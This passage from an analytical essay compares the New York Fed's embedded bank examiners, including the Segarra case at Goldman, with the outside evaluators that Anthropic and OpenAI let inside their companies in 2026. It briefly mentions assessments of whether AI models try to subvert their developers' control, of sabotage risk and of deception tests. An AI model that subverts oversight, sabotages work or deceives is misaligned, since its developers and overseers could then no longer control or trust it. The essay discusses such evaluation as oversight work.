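In November 2014 ProPublica reported on the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan, again using Segarra's recordings. Kim tells her that the senior official there wanted to see all the information before she would let examiners proceed, which "grinds everything to a halt". He says the legal and compliance specialists had no access to anything. Kim did not lead that team, so his account is second-hand. It is also evidence of a struggle for control among supervisors, which Beim called "bureaucratic infighting". Obstruction of this kind may help a bank even if the official responsible has no sympathy for it.

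JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Fed's inspector general reviewed the supervision that preceded the loss. As Senator Jeff Merkley told the hearing, a team from across the Fed had recommended a full examination of that office in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried it out. Dudley blamed a shortage of staff during the first stress tests and said the recommendation had not reached him. He added that another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had accepted primary responsibility. Senator Joe Manchin presented the review as more proof that the Fed was too cozy with banks. But a staff shortage would also explain the missed examination, and the hearing produced no evidence that anyone cancelled it to please JPMorgan.

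A leak that the New York Times reported the day before the hearing is stronger evidence for the influence of career ties. A New York Fed employee had given confidential supervisory information to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman, and who shared it with the bank's investment bankers. Both men later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015, and the Fed fined it another $36.3 million in 2016. The leak shows how useful a former examiner's friendships can be to a bank. But the authorities did punish the leak, and it does not show that either man had been lenient as an examiner.

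The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the independence of the Fed's examiners in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). It concluded that the Fed could reduce threats to their independence by carrying out its existing policies better. That criticism of the safeguards falls well short of a finding that banks had captured their examiners.

Two statistical studies are evidence against the strongest versions of the capture theory. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, and a bank that is among the largest in one district might not be in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses this to compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile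 results, and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. If supervisors simply served the banks, extra supervision should not have reduced risk. But the study measures how much attention a bank received, not whether examiners worked inside it, and Goldman is far larger than most of the banks in the study.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, perhaps because banks then had a greater need for people who understood the rules. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should have left mainly when enforcement was weak. An examiner who wants a job at a bank may therefore have reason to be demanding. Hirtle, Kovner, Plosser and Lucca all worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answers,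 although academic journals published both studies.

### What changed

In his 2014 testimony, Dudley listed many reforms, some of which predated Segarra. The New York Fed continued to move examiners to another bank after three to five years. It now also required teams to spend more time at headquarters, where they could compare banks and talk to senior managers. That partly reversed the policy of keeping examiners close to the bank.

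Dudley said the New York Fed had also begun to assess how willing examiners were to speak up, by looking at their "level of engagement with colleagues" and willingness to share insights. This was a much milder standard than Beim's, which would have rewarded examiners for being ready to contradict a manager. Segarra might well have failed even the milder one, since her managers mainly complained about how she engaged with colleagues.

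The rules on later employment had an obvious gap. For a year after leaving the Fed, senior supervisory officers and their deputies could not take paid work from a bank they had supervised, but more junior examiners could go straight to the bank they had examined. Beim wanted to bar all supervisors from joining any bank for three years, to make people choose between the two careers. Michel objected that the Fed would then have to pay much more to attract good people, who would have little reason to care about anything except keeping a job for life. In 2016 the Board extended the one-year ban to additional senior examiners, including the leaders of supervisory teams, which was far less than Beim had proposed.

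The day before the hearing, the Board announced two reviews of whether decision-makers heard about disagreements among supervisors. The inspector general carried out one and reported in 2016, four years after Segarra's dismissal, that employees' willingness to share their views varied among Reserve Banks, and even among teams at the same Reserve Bank.

Since then, the larger changes have been to what examiners may object to. In 2021 the Fed and other regulators adopted a rule that examiners may not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. In June 2025 the Fed announced that its examiners would no longer consider reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Later that year it told them to concentrate on material financial risks and not to focus too much on processes, procedures and documentation.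 It also planned to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026, and has announced a regional reorganisation. The work was still under way in October 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave a speech (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on modernizing regulation and supervision*).

An examiner today would have weaker grounds for an objection like Silva's to the Santander deal. In 2014 Dudley told Warren that supervisors might stop a legal transaction if the damage to a bank's reputation could threaten its safety. The New York Fed had applied that test to the Santander deal and decided the danger was too small. An examiner today could not cite reputational risk and would have to show that the deal threatened Goldman financially, which is unlikely because Santander was paying Goldman a fee. The examiner could still object if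 Goldman had implied that the Fed approved the deal.

Segarra's finding would also be harder to defend now. She found that Goldman's written policies fell short of a guidance letter, which is close to the kind of criticism the Fed now discourages. An examiner would first have to show that the missing policy exposed the bank to a material financial risk. Supporters of the changes can answer, as Michel did, that a bank should not have to satisfy an official's personal idea of good conduct. Narrower powers also leave examiners with less discretion for a bank to influence. But they could produce the same leniency that critics heard in the recordings, even if no examiner gave in to pressure from a bank.

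## What does the case imply for independent evaluators placed inside AI companies?

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every leading AI company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He said the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and that Anthropic would adopt it without waiting for its competitors. SE Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and then attacks it.

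The following month Anthropic gave this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR would see that information and publish its evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

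The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto a report.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded to Amodei's essay by promising the same kind of access. What followed was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors:

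- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of the kind in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

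Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and it said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, although he thought the four assessors were good choices and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

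### Comparison with the New York Fed

Embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners in where they sit and, at Anthropic, in how much they can see. Their powers are very different.

| | Examiner at Goldman, 2011–12 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The New York Fed | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR or Transluce |
| Who can end the access | Not Goldman | Anthropic | OpenAI; some pilots also have a fixed length |
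| Power to compel | Could demand any document; a finding could oblige the bank to act | None | None |
| Who can stop a finding | The examiner's superiors and Federal Reserve committees | METR; Anthropic can redact but not veto | The assessor's own organisation; OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Who may publish | The law barred supervisory staff from disclosing anything | METR | The assessors, after OpenAI has had a chance to review |
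| Money and careers | New York Fed salary; junior examiners could go straight to the bank they had examined | Donations, plus free use of AI companies' models; some staff have friends at those companies | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Rotation | To another bank after three to five years | First large assessment lasted eleven weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
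| Protection for a dissenting inspector | A federal statute that did not cover reports about guidance | Depends on METR as employer | Depends on each organisation as employer |

As a Fed examiner, Segarra had the legal power to make Goldman hand over its policies, but she could not tell the public that two of its divisions had none. Embedded evaluators are in the opposite position. METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, but it has no legal power to obtain a document that Anthropic wants to withhold or to make the company change anything.

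Being able to publish can partly substitute for legal power, because an evaluator may report that a company refused a request or removed a page. But this only works if somebody outside, such as a legislator or a large customer, cares enough to act, and it depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Some of Segarra's best evidence came from what employees told her, such as a Goldman executive's statement in a meeting that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator who heard something similar would need the company's confirmation or another source to publish it.

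Anthropic's promise not to veto reports addresses a danger that did not arise in Segarra's case. Goldman had no veto over her finding, and nothing in the published recordings shows the bank asking anyone to drop it. Her own superiors and a Federal Reserve committee stopped it. An evaluator at METR who reached an alarming conclusion would also have to persuade colleagues and managers before Anthropic saw a draft. Those managers might worry about being wrong in public, or about whether Anthropic would invite them back. Silva had a similar worry about his team's credibility. A promise from Anthropic can't settle how METR treats an employee who disagrees.

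### The first published assessments

The largest piece of work under the new arrangement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

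The estimate rests partly on an index of test scores, which METR found had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range is so wide, readers need the rest of the evidence to judge the conclusion, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since a guide to faster AI research could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. METR could at least tell its readers about the problem. It had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and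 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The New York Fed never gave the public a comparable notice. People learned through Segarra's lawsuit and recordings that officials had overturned her finding.

The redaction right was also broader than the October announcement had suggested. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything of interest in an assessment of a company's internal data. METR had started work in August, before the announcement, so older terms may explain the difference. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, there were only five redactions. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Deeper access may lead to heavier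 redaction, because an evaluator who sees more of a company's secrets will rely on them for more of the argument.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May it published a review of the company's February report on the risk that AI could automate research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote an updated review, but it also published the original review and recommended that people read that one.

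The dispute over Anthropic's August report is a better argument for putting evaluators inside the company, because nobody who had only the public version could have known that the private version was worded differently. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

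METR had some independence even before the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. That is encouraging, although a veto can influence what people write even if the company never uses it.

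In the February and August reviews of automated research, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, though it criticised the company's reasoning, presentation and reading of a threshold. A harder test would come if an evaluator decided a model was too dangerous to keep using, and stopping would cost the company a lot of money. Silva, after all, was willing to criticise Goldman's policy, but not to support a conclusion he thought he could not defend.

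### Was METR independent to begin with?

SE Gyges thinks it is strange even to call this arrangement regulatory capture, because METR was never a regulator and was never independent enough to be captured. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but most of its argument does not depend on them.

One problem is friendship between evaluators and the companies' employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people from auditing Anthropic. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement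 at any time, which everyone at METR must know.

The argument about money is more complicated. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of model use that the companies normally sell. SE Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew and a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects everyone understood where this money would end up, but admits to being unable to prove it.

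METR's published policies address some of this. METR is funded by donations, but cannot accept any that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That is a large sum for such a small organisation, and should make it easier for METR to risk offending a company. But the rule about employees does not cover investors, or foundations that investors fund. Disclosure also leaves the friendships in place. Beim worried about ties that form through daily contact, and some of METR's staff already had ties before Anthropic let them work inside the company.

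Cotra (2026) defends evaluators in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though not in reply to this essay. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that evaluators should publish enough of their evidence for outside scientists to reach their own view. This would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. The defence is good when the evidence is public, but it was much weaker in November, when readers had to rely on METR's judgment for most of what mattered.

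SE Gyges compares METR with a bank regulator who works for the government and will send bankers to prison if they do wrong. The New York Fed was less formidable than that. It had hundreds of supervisors, a legal right to documents and a place inside Goldman that Goldman could not take away, yet its officials still persuaded themselves to soften their conclusions. METR might still not be tough even if it had all these advantages. But Fed officials worried about asserting themselves even with that much legal protection, and evaluators who are inside a company by invitation have more reason to worry.

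### Safeguards that the case suggests

Segarra proposed the simplest safeguard when she offered to submit her conclusion and be overruled. If the New York Fed had required examiners to file their findings before managers could revise them, Silva would not have needed her agreement. Goldman would probably still have received the milder criticism, and she might still have lost her job. METR did something similar when it published its original review of the February report beside the updated one, which protected METR's first judgment from changes by Anthropic. An equivalent rule inside METR would require each evaluator to file a dated conclusion before senior colleagues edited it.

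Recorded dissent would go further by attaching the disagreement to the final decision. The Operating Committee could then have read Segarra's evidence in her own words instead of relying on Silva's account. An evaluator's dissent could also be made public. Brinsa notes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, so readers know the view may not have been unanimous. It would be more useful to read the reasons of anyone who disagreed. But a published dissent gives the company something to quote against the evaluator, much as Goldman quoted Silva's email against Segarra. It also does little for the dissenter's career. Segarra's managers knew that she disagreed, and this was part of their complaint about her.

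Segarra already had a separate reporting line, since Kim ran a department outside the Goldman team, but it did not help because Kim came to the same view as Silva. Segarra needed someone who could look at her evidence directly and did not have to work with either of them. Transluce has a similar route, since it can take disputes with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. This route is valuable when the company hides something from the public. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and the route exists for disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI. An evaluator whose own employer had softened a conclusion would need access to someone outside both organisations.

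Rotation would have done little for Segarra directly, since she was at Goldman for only seven months. More frequent rotation might have surrounded her with colleagues less attached to the bank, and the specialists from other banks did agree with her. But newcomers know less, and a team that stays for six weeks may leave just as it learns which questions to ask. METR would also struggle to rotate people because its staff is small, and moving someone from Anthropic to OpenAI would not end friendships across the field.

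The number of inspectors also seems to matter less than who employs them. The other specialists supported Segarra's conclusion, and the same hierarchy overruled them all. A second institution with its own right to report could have said publicly that Goldman's policies were inadequate, whatever the New York Fed decided. OpenAI has four assessors, but it has given them largely different subjects, so one cannot easily check another's conclusion. Having two of them examine the same question separately would be better. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also stop inviting the strictest, and it may have other business with them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

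A legal mandate could stop a company from choosing or dismissing its evaluators, and could give evaluators the right to demand documents. The New York Fed already had these powers in 2012, and they did not protect Segarra's finding. A better whistleblower law might have helped her after she was dismissed. Her federal claim failed because she had reported a breach of guidance rather than law, and evaluators would be even more likely to have this problem. Cotra argues that the methods for measuring loss of control over AI are unsettled and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so an evaluator will often find something worrying that breaks no rule. A statute would have to protect reports of serious risk as well as illegality.

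Legislators would also have to decide whether evaluators could still publish. If they copied bank supervision in full, evaluators would gain the power Segarra had but lose the freedom to publish, which she also lacked. A law is unlikely to come quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Until a law passes, companies will decide whether evaluators who criticise them may come back.
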